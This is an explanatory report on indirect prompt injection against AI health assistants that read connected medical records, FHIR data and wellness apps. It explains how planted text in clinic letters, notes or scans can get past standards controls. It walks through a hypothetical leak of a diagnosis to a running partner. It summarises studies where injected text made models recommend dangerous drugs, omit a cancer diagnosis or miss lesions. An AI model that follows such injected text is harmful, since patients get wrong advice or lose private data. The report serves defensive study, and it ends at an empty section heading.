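# Indirect prompt injection through connected health data and wellness apps

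## How health data reaches an AI assistant and how text in it can act as an instruction

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user manipulates an AI assistant by putting text in a document it later reads, such as a web page, an email or a medical letter. When the assistant reads the document while helping the user, the text changes what the assistant says or does. The user may never see the text, and its author doesn't need access to the user's account.

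Paying US users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, have been able to connect their medical records since January 2026, and OpenAI opened a similar ChatGPT feature to US users in July. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, including people who have not connected any health data. Many assistants can also send messages, search the web or update a stored profile, so a sentence buried in a medical record can have effects outside the conversation.

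### Why a model has no firm line between data and orders

The large language model at the core of such an assistant works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. When a user asks what a recent blood test means, the application gives the model one long text containing the developer's instructions, then the user's question, then the lab report and perhaps a doctor's note that the application has fetched. The model has no separate channel for the lab report, and its answer is a continuation of the whole text.

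Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison misleads people, because a language model only predicts the next token and has nowhere to make that separation. He doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely.

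Developers label each part of the text as the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning or material returned by tools, and training teaches the model to give each a different authority. The model should use material from tools as information but never follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the model's internal activity reflects those labels. They put identical passages of web text under each label in turn and trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of a model's reasoning, the average probability that the classifier assigned to reasoning was 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every passage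 carried the user's label, so the result depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label. In a further 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least role confusion to 70% where it found the most.

A model's internal states can carry information about whether a command is there to be carried out or only summarised. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of an email that requests a database deletion when the user wants only a summary of the email. The researchers wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command appeared in one role or the other, with and without quotation marks, and used a classifier to identify the role from the internal states of two small open models. The classifier scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when they reversed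 the link between quotation marks and role so that it could not rely on punctuation. In separate tests with tools, however, models of this kind still followed injected commands.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the prompts that Yu and colleagues used to detect the distinction, the user's wording stated what the command was for, and nothing in the command was made to look as if it came from someone else. Ye and colleagues tested text whose style conflicted with its label, a conflict that an attacker creates on purpose. So the distinction is probably one of several influences inside the model, and an attacker can write text that competes with it. A model therefore cannot *reliably* tell data from instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, labels and written warnings are useful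 engineering but do not make a hard security boundary.

### Who injects, and what the assistant can then do

In direct prompt injection, the user types manipulative text into the conversation. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who persuades a poorly secured hospital system to list other patients' diagnoses. In indirect prompt injection, the text comes from a third party, and the user is usually the victim.

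Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that an application that retrieves outside text blurs the line between data and instructions. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, and the harms they listed included data theft, fraud and falsified summaries.

The harm an injection can do depends on what the assistant can reach. A model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it makes a tool call, which is a request to run a function. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the stream of text. Anthropic's *Health Data Avatar (HDA)*, a listing for an add-on that lets Claude search a person's medical files, names two such functions, one that fetches a list of the files and one that fetches a file's transcript. Claude's connection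 to HealthEx, a company that collects patients' records, works similarly. According to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026), the model requests only the categories of information that look relevant to the question, such as medications, recent lab reports or doctors' notes.

An assistant that chooses and makes tool calls over several steps is called an agent. Each result is added to the text the model uses to choose its next call, so a note fetched in the first step can affect what the agent does in the third.

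OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies two terms from security engineering, source and sink, to ChatGPT. A source is a place where untrusted content enters. A sink is a capability that does harm if misused, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. An attacker needs both to steal data. If an assistant reads a letter containing an attacker's instructions, it still cannot leak the health record unless it has a way to send information out. An outsider also has no way in if the assistant reads only what its user types. Connected health assistants often have both a source and a sink, and David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much damage through the assistant as with direct access to its tools.

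### The routes into the conversation, and who writes along the way

The longest route starts in a hospital's electronic record. From there, the data goes to the patient portal (the website where patients see their records), then to an aggregator (a company that gathers records from many providers), and finally to the assistant.

A note in a hospital record often has several authors, even though it carries one clinician's name. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from the intensive care unit of one US academic hospital. In the notes of resident physicians (doctors still in training), 50% of the text was copied from elsewhere in the chart, 34% came from templates and 16% was typed or dictated. They also checked 173 of the residents' notes by hand and found another author's words in 46% of them. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia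 (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million routine notes duplicated earlier documentation, split evenly between the author's own past notes and other people's. Documents from outside add more authors, and Goh and colleagues single out imported clinical notes and external documents as places where injected instructions could sit.

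Patients also write text that ends up in the record. *Patients Contributing to Visit Notes* (Walker, Leveille and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot at four US academic health centres in which patients could send up to 2,000 characters about their health through the portal before an appointment. Of the 74 clinicians whose answers were counted, 52 usually or always put some or all of that text into the visit note. Fewer than half of the invited clinicians responded, and enthusiastic ones may be overrepresented. Still, the pilot shows that text typed into a website can reach a note under a doctor's name through ordinary use. The note can then leave the clinic, because US patients have had access to virtually everything in their electronic records, including clinicians' notes, since April 2021.

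The data then passes through an aggregator. HealthEx draws on more than 50,000 health systems, according to Kahn, and its entry on the US government's Medicare site, *HealthEx*, lists clinical notes and imaging reports among the data it handles. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* named b.well as the company linking ChatGPT to US providers. Patients on b.well's network can skip the portal login. *b.well Connected Health*, a profile from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes an identity check followed by a search for the person's records. The check verifies the patient's identity but not who wrote the records.

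The aggregator also adds its own text. b.well's *Data Refinery* describes converting records into FHIR, the main standard for exchanging health records, then adding consumer-friendly descriptions and producing patient summaries for AI systems to use. The company tracks each item back to its original source, which helps, but knowing which hospital supplied a note does not reveal who wrote a paragraph pasted into it.

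In the second, shorter route, a wearable or food app passes data to Apple Health on an iPhone or Health Connect on an Android phone, and the assistant reads it there. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, lists Oura, Garmin, Strava and MyFitnessPal among the products that can send data to ChatGPT this way. Text in this data can come from the user, the app makers, or whoever supplies the content the apps display. Far fewer strangers can add text here than to a hospital record. Most of the data is measurements, such as heart rate, which have no room for a sentence. Meals and workouts can have names that somebody typed, but whether those names reach the assistant depends on the app.

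Outside text on this route is most likely to come from a business the user has chosen to deal with, which may have its own reasons to steer advice. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a provider that controlled only the content about its own product and knew nothing about the user. Instructions in that content made the user more likely to accept the product in all 18 combinations of software environment and simulated user, with an average gain of 77.4 percentage points in the most affected environment. The tasks covered shopping, travel, software and office work, and the simulated users were language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real person with a fitness app. In health apps too, permission to publish content does not include authority to direct the assistant that reads it.

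On the third route, the user uploads a PDF or a photo. The possible writers are whoever produced the document and anyone who could alter the file before the user received it. According to Anthropic's listing, Health Data Avatar turns scans and handwritten letters into text and summarises them in the user's preferred language, so the model may work from a transcript that differs from the page. Users can compare the two and correct the transcript. Images can also carry instructions. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions placed in text or images made models worse at detecting malignant lesions. Unlike automatic syncing, uploading requires the user to choose a file, but the user may not have read all of it.

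### Text that orders and text that persuades

Injected text either instructs the model to do something or tries to persuade it with a false claim, such as a specialist opinion that no specialist gave. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) demonstrates the persuasive kind on a system in which several AI agents discuss a medical case. The system recommended preventive medication when given the unaltered record of a newborn exposed to HIV. It recommended reassurance instead after the researchers added one note that attributed a different view to expert consensus.

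Text in a medical record can persuade a model without being mistaken for an instruction. An assistant that summarises the record is supposed to believe a specialist's letter, at least provisionally, so even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would let a false opinion through as data. Suspicious phrasing is also hard to filter out, because clinical notes are full of recommendations and orders to colleagues, pharmacists and patients. A filter that removed every imperative would remove much of the treatment plan.

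Real attacks often combine the two. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with a plausible pretext. It compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Three outcomes and one hypothetical case

A successful injection into health data can end in three ways. The assistant can disclose private data to someone who should not have it, which security researchers call exfiltration. It can take an action the user did not ask for, such as changing a stored list of medications, or it can give wrong health advice. Disclosure and unwanted actions require a sink, which is a software function that can send data out or make changes, and a designer can remove or guard it. Wrong advice can do harm without such a function, because the user only has to read the answer and act on it.

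In a hypothetical case, a user who has connected both hospital records and a running watch asks the assistant, in a single request, to summarise their recent visits and send their running partner a training plan. The second task comes from OpenAI's help page, which mentions sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data as the sort of sharing that calls for extra checks.

The assistant makes a tool call to fetch the visit notes. The notes include a letter that the hospital imported from another clinic, and the letter contains a passage by an unknown author. The passage may have been in the original letter, or somebody may have pasted it in later. The user has never read it. The assistant then fetches the running data, writes the summary, drafts the plan and makes a last tool call to send the message.

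The letter is the source, and the message is the most obvious sink. If the assistant follows the passage, it could include details from the visit notes in the message or send the message to a stranger. It could also change the stored medication list, though the user never asked for that. Or it could write in the summary that hard training is safe when the cardiologist advised against it, in which case every tool call would look normal.

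The user asked for a message, and a sensible training plan has to draw on health data, so a rule against ever sending health data would block the request. The assistant has to send the weekly mileage and withhold the diagnosis, while the text it reads includes a passage whose author may want the diagnosis sent.

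## What health data standards check and what they let through

The imported letter in that example could pass from the other clinic to the assistant without breaking any health data standard. These standards cover which fields a record may have, who may read it and how it moves between systems. HL7, which publishes FHIR, does not promise more than that. *FHIR Security*, the security page for the current release, describes FHIR as "not a security protocol" and leaves encryption and login to other standards that developers use alongside it.

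### One blood test, field by field

FHIR divides a record into resources, each of a fixed type. A blood result is an Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a letter or clinic note usually arrives as a DocumentReference. HL7's *Real-world patient*, a sample Observation for developers, reports one glucose measurement. It identifies the test by the code 15074-8 from LOINC, an international catalogue of laboratory tests. The value is 6.3, the unit is mmol/L and the normal range is 3.1 to 6.2, so another code marks the result as high. A false number in these fields could mislead a model, but the value field cannot hold a sentence.

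A FHIR Observation can include a free-text note alongside its coded value. One example in *MyHealtheVet use of PGHD*, a draft FHIR guide for health data that patients record themselves, has a coded blood sugar value of 100 mg/dL and a typed remark about a normal supper-time measurement.

Most resources can also carry a narrative, a version for human readers in a restricted form of HTML. In the glucose sample, software generated the narrative from the coded fields, so it only repeats them. But HL7's draft rules for the next release allow a narrative to include human-edited text that isn't in the coded data, and they set no limit on its length. A resource may even be almost entirely text, because older systems often stored a whole entry as one block. A status flag distinguishes a generated narrative from one with additional content, but the system that produced the record sets the flag.

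Attached documents have the most room for injected instructions. HL7 warns that attachments are riskier than ordinary resources because some contain executable code. But a language model will read a letter in plain English, which can carry instructions without containing any code.

An app could pass only the codes and numbers to the model. This would shut out most injected text while losing little that the model needs to answer a question about a single glucose result. But it would also remove the text needed to answer a question about what the cardiologist recommended, along with every text-only record from an older system.

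In Apple Health and Health Connect, a heart-rate entry has a value, a time and the name of the app or device that supplied it. Health Connect also has optional title and notes fields for exercise and sleep sessions and a name field for meals, and Apple Health lets an app attach details such as the name of a food. These fields offer little room for injected instructions compared with a clinic letter. But Apple Health can also store FHIR records from a hospital, including the text they contain.

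### Why FHIR bans scripts from the narrative

A narrative may not contain scripts, forms or embedded frames. The ban reflects security problems with an older HL7 format for clinical documents. In SMART Health IT's *Security vulnerabilities in C-CDA Display using CDA.xsl* (2014), the developer Josh Mandel reported three flaws in the stylesheet HL7 supplied for turning these documents into web pages. Many makers of record systems had adopted it. Two of the flaws let an outside document run its own code in the viewer, and the third could leak the page's address to an outside server.

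SMART Health IT's *Case study* describes the effect on one commercial record system, which Mandel did not name. The page address contained the key to the clinician's logged-in session, so a document that leaked the address also exposed the session key. The company had a fix in place five days after the report. Mandel then found a second document viewer, inside the product's message inbox for clinicians, with a different flaw. Patients could send documents to that inbox, and Mandel warned that a malicious one could have spread from clinician to clinician through their address books. The company fixed that flaw within days too.

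Grahame Grieve, one of FHIR's original designers, reviewed the three flaws in Health Intersections' *CDA Security Issues and implications for FHIR* (2014). FHIR already prohibited active content, but Grieve concluded that its formal definitions and reference software needed tightening. The standard definitions now reject scripts in a narrative, and HL7 tells developers to be careful with external images and links, which can still leak information. New display flaws still appear. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-62293* (2026) describes one in HAPI FHIR's validation software, where malicious metadata could run code in the browser of anyone who opened a scan report. The developers have fixed it.

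Banning scripts works because software can find the forbidden tag and reject the document without interpreting its text. The ban does not stop an injected passage, which can be an ordinary paragraph in permitted formatting. In 2014 the document's author gained the access of the clinician who opened it. With an AI assistant, the author may similarly gain the access of the user who asked for a summary.

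### Encryption, login and consent

HL7 recommends using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, to encrypt all exchanges of real patient data. According to HL7 training slides, TLS lets an app check that it reached the intended server and that the connection was authenticated, encrypted and protected against alteration. For the imported letter, this establishes that the assistant received what the hospital's server sent, including the passage if it was already in the letter.

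Login and consent usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an app access without sharing a password. An authorisation server checks who is asking and what the patient has agreed to, then issues a token that the app presents with each request. The token shows that the assistant may read the record on the patient's behalf, but it provides no information about who wrote the record. HL7 also tells servers to check anyone who adds data, which should stop a stranger from writing into a chart through the FHIR interface. That check would not block the clinic that sent the letter, because the clinic was authorised to send it.

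These controls also fail in practice. In 2021 the security researcher Alissa Knight tested three live FHIR interfaces, and the security company Approov published the work. According to Healthcare IT News' *Playing with FHIR*, the three served 48 apps and interfaces with data from 25,000 providers and payers, and 53% of the mobile apps she tested had access keys or tokens written into their code. A single patient's login gave access to more than 4 million patient and clinician records, as Fierce Healthcare also reported.

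Grieve (2021), in *Security Report published*, responded that "Nothing found is inherent to FHIR" and told the companies concerned to fix the problems at once. None of the main hospital record systems featured in the report. A patient group within HL7 (2021) said in a proposed response that the flawed apps were most commonly data aggregators, the kind of company that now connects people's records to AI assistants. The tests are five years old and are weak evidence about any particular aggregator today, but they show that a system can require a valid login and use a standard data format while keeping almost no separation between patients' records.

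HL7 later accepted a request, *Security Page should mention oWASP page up front*, to direct developers to the lists of common software flaws kept by OWASP, a security non-profit. In December 2021, *Please secure your #FHIR API and Apps* (2021) announced new wording in the specification about encryption, error messages and keeping scripts out of narratives. These changes are only advice. HL7 acknowledges on its security page that nothing in FHIR requires any security, so a server can return correctly formed records to the wrong person.

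### What a SMART scope can narrow

SMART on FHIR is HL7's set of rules for connecting apps to record systems, and its permissions are called scopes. In the scope `patient/Observation.rs`, `patient` limits the app to one patient, `Observation` limits it to one type of resource, and `rs` lets it read and search. The other letters are `c` for create, `u` for update and `d` for delete. A `user/` scope covers everything the logged-in person can see, which for a hospital doctor may be thousands of patients. A `system/` scope works with no user present.

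Scopes can be narrower still. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, gives the example of an app that may read one patient's laboratory results and no other observations. An assistant with only that permission would never receive the imported letter. Keeping whole categories of document away from the model is probably the most useful thing a scope can do against injection.

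A scope cannot withhold clinical notes from an assistant that summarises recent visits, because the visits are recorded in those notes. A scope also does not separate a lab value from the free-text note in the same Observation resource, because permission to read the resource covers both.

The write permissions are coarse as well. HL7's *SMART App Launch* notes that an app that only needs to add blood pressure readings must get permission to add observations of every kind. A wildcard scope covers all resource types, including any the server adds later, such as genetic data. For the goal of reading all available data about a patient, one of HL7's own examples lists `patient/*.cruds`, which also allows an app to create, change and delete records, although `patient/*.rs` would be enough.

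HL7 advises apps to request only the access they need, in line with the security principle of least privilege. The server makes the final decision and may grant less or more access than the app requested.

### Validation, audit logs, Provenance and signatures

Format validation is the only one of these measures that examines the content of a record. HL7's list of checks includes whether every field exists in the specification and appears the right number of times, whether values have the right type, and whether codes are real. Any text is valid in a note field. HL7's current draft also describes an option for servers to warn about or reject HTML inside certain text fields, but this does not catch ordinary sentences.

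According to one line on the security page, developers should also check that input "does not contain content that would cause unwanted system behavior", which describes an injected instruction exactly. The suggested tests use malformed data and known kinds of injection attack. These tests suit software with a precise definition of acceptable input, but nobody has such a definition for a paragraph in a doctor's letter. For example, "stop the anticoagulant before the procedure" may be a correct instruction in one patient's record and a dangerous fabrication in another's.

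FHIR's AuditEvent resource provides audit logs of who did what and when, so that staff can later look for intrusion or misuse. If the assistant in the running example leaked a diagnosis, a log might show that it fetched the letter and then a medication list that nobody had asked for, which would help an investigator. But the log does not stop the second request, and an assistant with a legitimate reason to check medications would leave the same entry. HL7 also warns that web logs need as much protection as patient records, because even the addresses of requests reveal a good deal about a patient.

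A Provenance resource describes the people, organisations and processes behind a record. HL7's *Resource Provenance* calls it a foundation for assessing authenticity and enabling trust. Of these measures, it comes closest to establishing who wrote the text, which is the question injection raises. For the imported letter, it could identify the sending clinic, the clinician and the software that imported it.

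Provenance is still a weak guide to where a single sentence came from. It normally describes a whole resource. Extensions let it describe one field, but a clinic note is often one field with several authors, and a pasted paragraph takes on the Provenance of the note around it. The system that creates the record also supplies its Provenance, so the Provenance is only as reliable as that system. Even when the named author is correct, the text may be unsafe, because a clinician can copy a misleading passage in good faith and sign the result.

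Digital signatures give stronger evidence, but on the narrower question of whether content has changed since it was signed. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the exact content, and anyone with the matching public key can use that value to check for changes. In HL7's *Example Provenance/consent-signature (JSON)*, the signature sits in a Provenance resource that points to one particular version of a patient's consent form. A signature from the other clinic would show whether somebody added the passage to the imported letter after it left the clinic. If the passage was already there when the clinician signed, the signature covers it along with the rest of the letter.

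Signatures are also hard to use in practice because they cover only the exact content that was signed. They do not carry over to a converted record, a summary or a transcript, which is often what the model reads. To use a signature, the assistant's developer would have to keep the signed original and compare it with the version given to the model.

### Labels for text that an AI wrote

HL7's main recent work on AI concerns records that AI systems produce. Its guide *AI Transparency on FHIR*, which went to a vote in January 2026 and was still under revision in August, describes two ways to mark these records. One is a short label, AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The other is a Provenance resource that can identify the model, the prompt, the patient data the model received and any person who reviewed the output. After the vote, HL7 made the label mandatory for systems that follow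 the guide.

Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) reports a meeting in which John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security group, described the guide's sole purpose as transparency about the use of AI. Detecting AI involvement is outside its scope. According to HL7, a label is a statement by the system that produced the data, so a missing label does not prove that a person wrote the text. The guide's security section covers keeping prompts and model descriptions confidential, but not patient data that could misdirect the model.

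The guide could still help after an attack. HL7 wants users to be able to find every record a faulty model or prompt has affected. If the Provenance also lists the documents the model read, the same kind of search could find every summary that drew on a malicious letter. This works only if each system along the way records its inputs, and the guide's current version gives no instructions for chains of AI systems that feed one another.

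Malte Sussdorff, a developer who has used the guide in two German medical practices with about ten doctors, handles such a chain by hand. One model turns dictation into text. Software then removes identifying details, and a second model proposes FHIR resources for a doctor to approve. Sussdorff's team saves the dictated text separately, with its own Provenance, before the second model reads it. If a proposed record contains a claim that nobody dictated, an investigator can compare the record with the saved text.

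A US government page, *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, covers AI systems that read health records and act on them. It describes how developers can place the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, on top of FHIR. It recommends deciding which data the AI can access and whether it can write as well as read, giving the example of an agent that proposes an order for a human to sign. It also lists encryption, login and audit logs, but the list does not cover instructions hidden in the text of a record.

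### Two ways of giving a model FHIR tools

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives models 14 tools and 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Some tools search the patient's record, including lab results, medication orders and clinical notes. Others create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, so a sentence from a note fetched early can still be in the model's context when it writes a prescription much later.

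In the terms of the previous section, the clinical notes are a source, and the orders and messages are sinks. The software carries out each call without waiting for a clinician's approval, which is reasonable in a test on de-identified records but would be reckless in a clinic. Each task has its own server, isolated from the others and loaded with the record for that case. The software logs every call.

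PhysicianBench measures clinical ability and contains no attacks, but its results bear on how easily staff could spot one. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models in the May 2026 paper, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% three times out of three. Newer models may do better. While ordinary mistakes are this common, a reviewer who finds a wrong order has little reason to suspect that an attack in a note caused it.

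*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on reviewing care after the event. A typical question is whether staff followed a protocol. The agent can retrieve records and notes for one patient, run calculations and consult a fixed set of policy documents. It then returns a verdict of yes, no, too little data or medically ambiguous, with citations. It doesn't need to prescribe or message anyone. The software logs every retrieval and calculation so a reviewer can replay the investigation.

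The 16 systems in the test reached the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When Chatrath and colleagues also required that the investigation had taken no prohibited shortcuts, accuracy fell by between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points. The logs can reveal such shortcuts even when the verdict is right. The systems were also more prone to give a firm verdict on an unclear case than to hold back on a clear one. That tendency would probably help an attacker who plants a false specialist opinion, because the opinion supplies the certainty that the record lacks.

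### What read-only and single-patient access would prevent

The SMART scope `patient/*.rs` limits an assistant to one patient's record and to reading and searching it. If the server enforces the read-only part, an injected instruction cannot make the assistant change a medication list, place an order or send a message through the record system. It also cannot make the assistant save misleading text into the chart, where a clinician or another assistant might later rely on it. The server refuses these requests even if the injected text causes the model to send them.

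The single-patient limit is most useful for hospital staff, because a doctor's login may reach thousands of charts, and a note in one of them should not be able to make the assistant search the rest. Here too, the server must enforce the limit, and the interfaces that Knight tested in 2021 did not. The limit adds much less protection for someone who connects their own records to a consumer assistant, because the assistant can normally reach only one patient's records anyway, and that patient's diagnosis is what an attacker would want.

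Neither limit applies outside the record system. An assistant with read-only access to one person's chart may also have a web search tool or an email account, which FHIR permissions do not cover. In this report's recurring example, read-only access would prevent the assistant from changing the medication list if that list were stored in the hospital's system. The assistant could still include the diagnosis in the message to the running partner and tell the user that hard training is safe.

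## Experiments on injected text and medical advice

Several research groups have measured how often injected text leads to wrong medical advice, and report attack success rates from below 20% to 100%. Most added the text to the user's message. A few put it in a letter, an image or a retrieved document, and only these studies resemble an assistant reading connected health records.

### Text added to the user's message

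Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between a patient and an assistant for a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They used 12 scenarios and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario on each model three times with injected text and three times without.

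The simulated patient described a complaint, asked for a treatment and later asked whether it was safe. In the injected conversations, software added text to the treatment request before the model received it. In some scenarios, the text promoted a product, such as red ginseng, with claims tailored to the patient's condition. For the most dangerous drugs, the text cited invented studies and guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model's main recommendation was unsafe.

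Injected text led the models to make the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without it. With injected text, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice in every conversation, and Claude did in 30 of 36. Claude refused all three times to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient, while the other two models recommended it in every run. The unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations after the patient asked about safety.

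Injection succeeded in 33 of 36 trials of the extremely high-harm scenarios, which included thalidomide in pregnancy and an opioid that interacts dangerously with some antidepressants. The paper's scenario table lists five such scenarios, and each had nine runs, which would make 45 trials. The results probably count one of the five in the next category down. The overall total of 102 is the same either way.

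All three models were small. In October 2025 the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on larger models, this time using code in the user's browser to alter the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Five runs of one scenario are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that the problem is not limited to small models.

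The model received the added text as the patient's own words, which it probably gives more weight than a letter it has fetched. The 94% figure is therefore not an estimate for connected records.

In a related study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models summaries of 200 real hospital notes and put the attack in the developer's instructions, which carry even more authority. GPT-4o recommended a Covid-19 vaccine for 88% of the patients without the attack and 6% with it. Its recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 1% to 61%. Newer models were no more robust than older ones, which is partly to be expected because a model should generally do what its developer tells it. The results matter to someone choosing a health app from an unknown company, but they do not show what the same model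 would do with the same words in a clinic letter.

### False claims that give no order

The newborn HIV case from Sakib and colleagues depended on one false claim. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such claims. It is a benchmark of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, most of them from exams. For each wrong option, a language model wrote a plausible false sentence supporting it. The researchers then asked each question twice, once alone and once with one of the false sentences.

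Researchers tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. One injected sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attack success rate, meaning the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, was 51.5%. Most of these wrong answers matched the option that the sentence supported.

GPT-5.4, at medium effort, lost 36% of its correct answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high effort, scored highest on the unaltered questions, at 83.5%, but lost 65% of its correct answers. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly more resistant but both Gemini models less resistant.

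Claims succeeded much less often when they appeared to come from the patient. Sentences that the researchers attributed to a guideline, discharge note or similar authority succeeded 69.5% of the time, and sentences with no stated source 65.2%, but the rate was 18.5% when the same kind of claim came from the patient. This is a problem for connected records, because a claim that a model would have doubted from a patient can reach it in a visit note under a doctor's name.

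Correct information in the prompt helped protect the models. In a second version of the test, Zhou and colleagues gave them a true sentence supporting the right option along with false ones supporting all the others. Only 18.7% of the correct answers then changed, and the figure was under 10% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A long medical record may offer similar protection if it also includes, say, the cardiologist's original advice against hard training, but not if the false passage is the only entry on the subject.

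A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers also judged 89 answers that models had given after reading a false sentence. The panel classed 34 (38%) as wrong, reliant on the false claim and potentially seriously harmful. At least 75 of the 89 were wrong, a much larger share than in the full test, so the 38% comes from a sample of mostly misled answers. The figure falls to 20% when counting only answers that both reviewers independently classed this way. The panel found the injected sentence clearly false in only 73% of cases, so some of the answers counted as failures may be reasonable responses to a debatable claim.

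Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, reused 8,627 of these questions to compare two kinds of false sentence, one that gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer and one that only asserted the answer was right. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the invented evidence and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. Two open models showed the same pattern at higher rates.

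The assertion was also harder to notice afterwards, because GPT-5.4's visible answer omitted it in 87% of cases, compared with 52% for the invented evidence. A user reading the answer would often have no hint that anything besides the medical facts had influenced it. The exam format may explain part of this, since hospital letters don't contain statements about which option is correct. The closest equivalent in a record is probably a specialist's conclusion given without reasons, which is common in real letters.

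Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash repeated harmful next steps from a clinician's mistaken input. GPT-5 did so consistently in 35.6% of the mild-harm cases. Prompts warning that the clinician might be inexperienced or unsure cut this to 6.8% or less, and the models still benefited from correct expert input. Warnings did less in MedMisBench, where telling models that the added context might be false lowered attack success by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

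### Instructions inside letters and scans

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the imported letter in the running example. They hid instructions in the middle of 50 discharge letters from a hospital database and asked Google's open model Gemma 3 27B about the letters. In one test the instruction was to leave out the patient's illnesses, and in the other it was to recommend a particular blood-pressure drug. They presented each instruction in two ways.

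Gemma recommended the drug for 35 of the 50 letters with the first presentation, for all 50 with the second, and for none of the unaltered letters. With the first presentation, Gemma cited a prescribing note as its reason in 30 of the 50 answers, which would give a careful reader a clue. With the second, the answers contained no such clue and listed the drug as an ordinary option among others.

Omissions were even harder to notice. In one case, Gemma's summary of the unaltered letter included a kidney cancer diagnosis, while its summary of the altered letter offered only general reassurance. Two physicians judged a sample of 234 answers from the study and flagged almost none of those from the omission test. A patient could catch the missing diagnosis by reading the original letter, but patients ask for summaries partly so they don't have to read the original.

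The injected text in this experiment sat inside a medical letter, so the attacker controlled only the data. But the researchers put the whole letter into the prompt themselves instead of having an assistant fetch it through a tool call. They used open models because the monitor that is the paper's main subject requires access to the model's internal activity. The rates may not be the same for the commercial models that people connect to their records.

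In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Nature Communications, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues made 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT and MRI scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They inserted an instruction to overlook the lesion into the written prompt, the image itself or an image shown just before it.

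Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of the lesions. The researchers therefore measured attack success roughly as the *rise* in missed lesions:

- GPT-4o missed 22% without injection and 89% with it, a rise of 67 percentage points.
- Reka Core went from 41% to 92%.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 57%.
- Claude 3 Opus went from 35% to 70%, although the paper reports its attack success as 33%.

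Faint text that a person would easily overlook worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Two of the three placements put the instruction in an image, as if a user had uploaded a scan that somebody else had altered. The third, a written prompt, belongs with the user-side attacks above. Asking the models to behave ethically, or having a second copy of the model check the first answer, helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are now old, and the test set was small, with 18 images.

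### Counting serious harm separately from attack success

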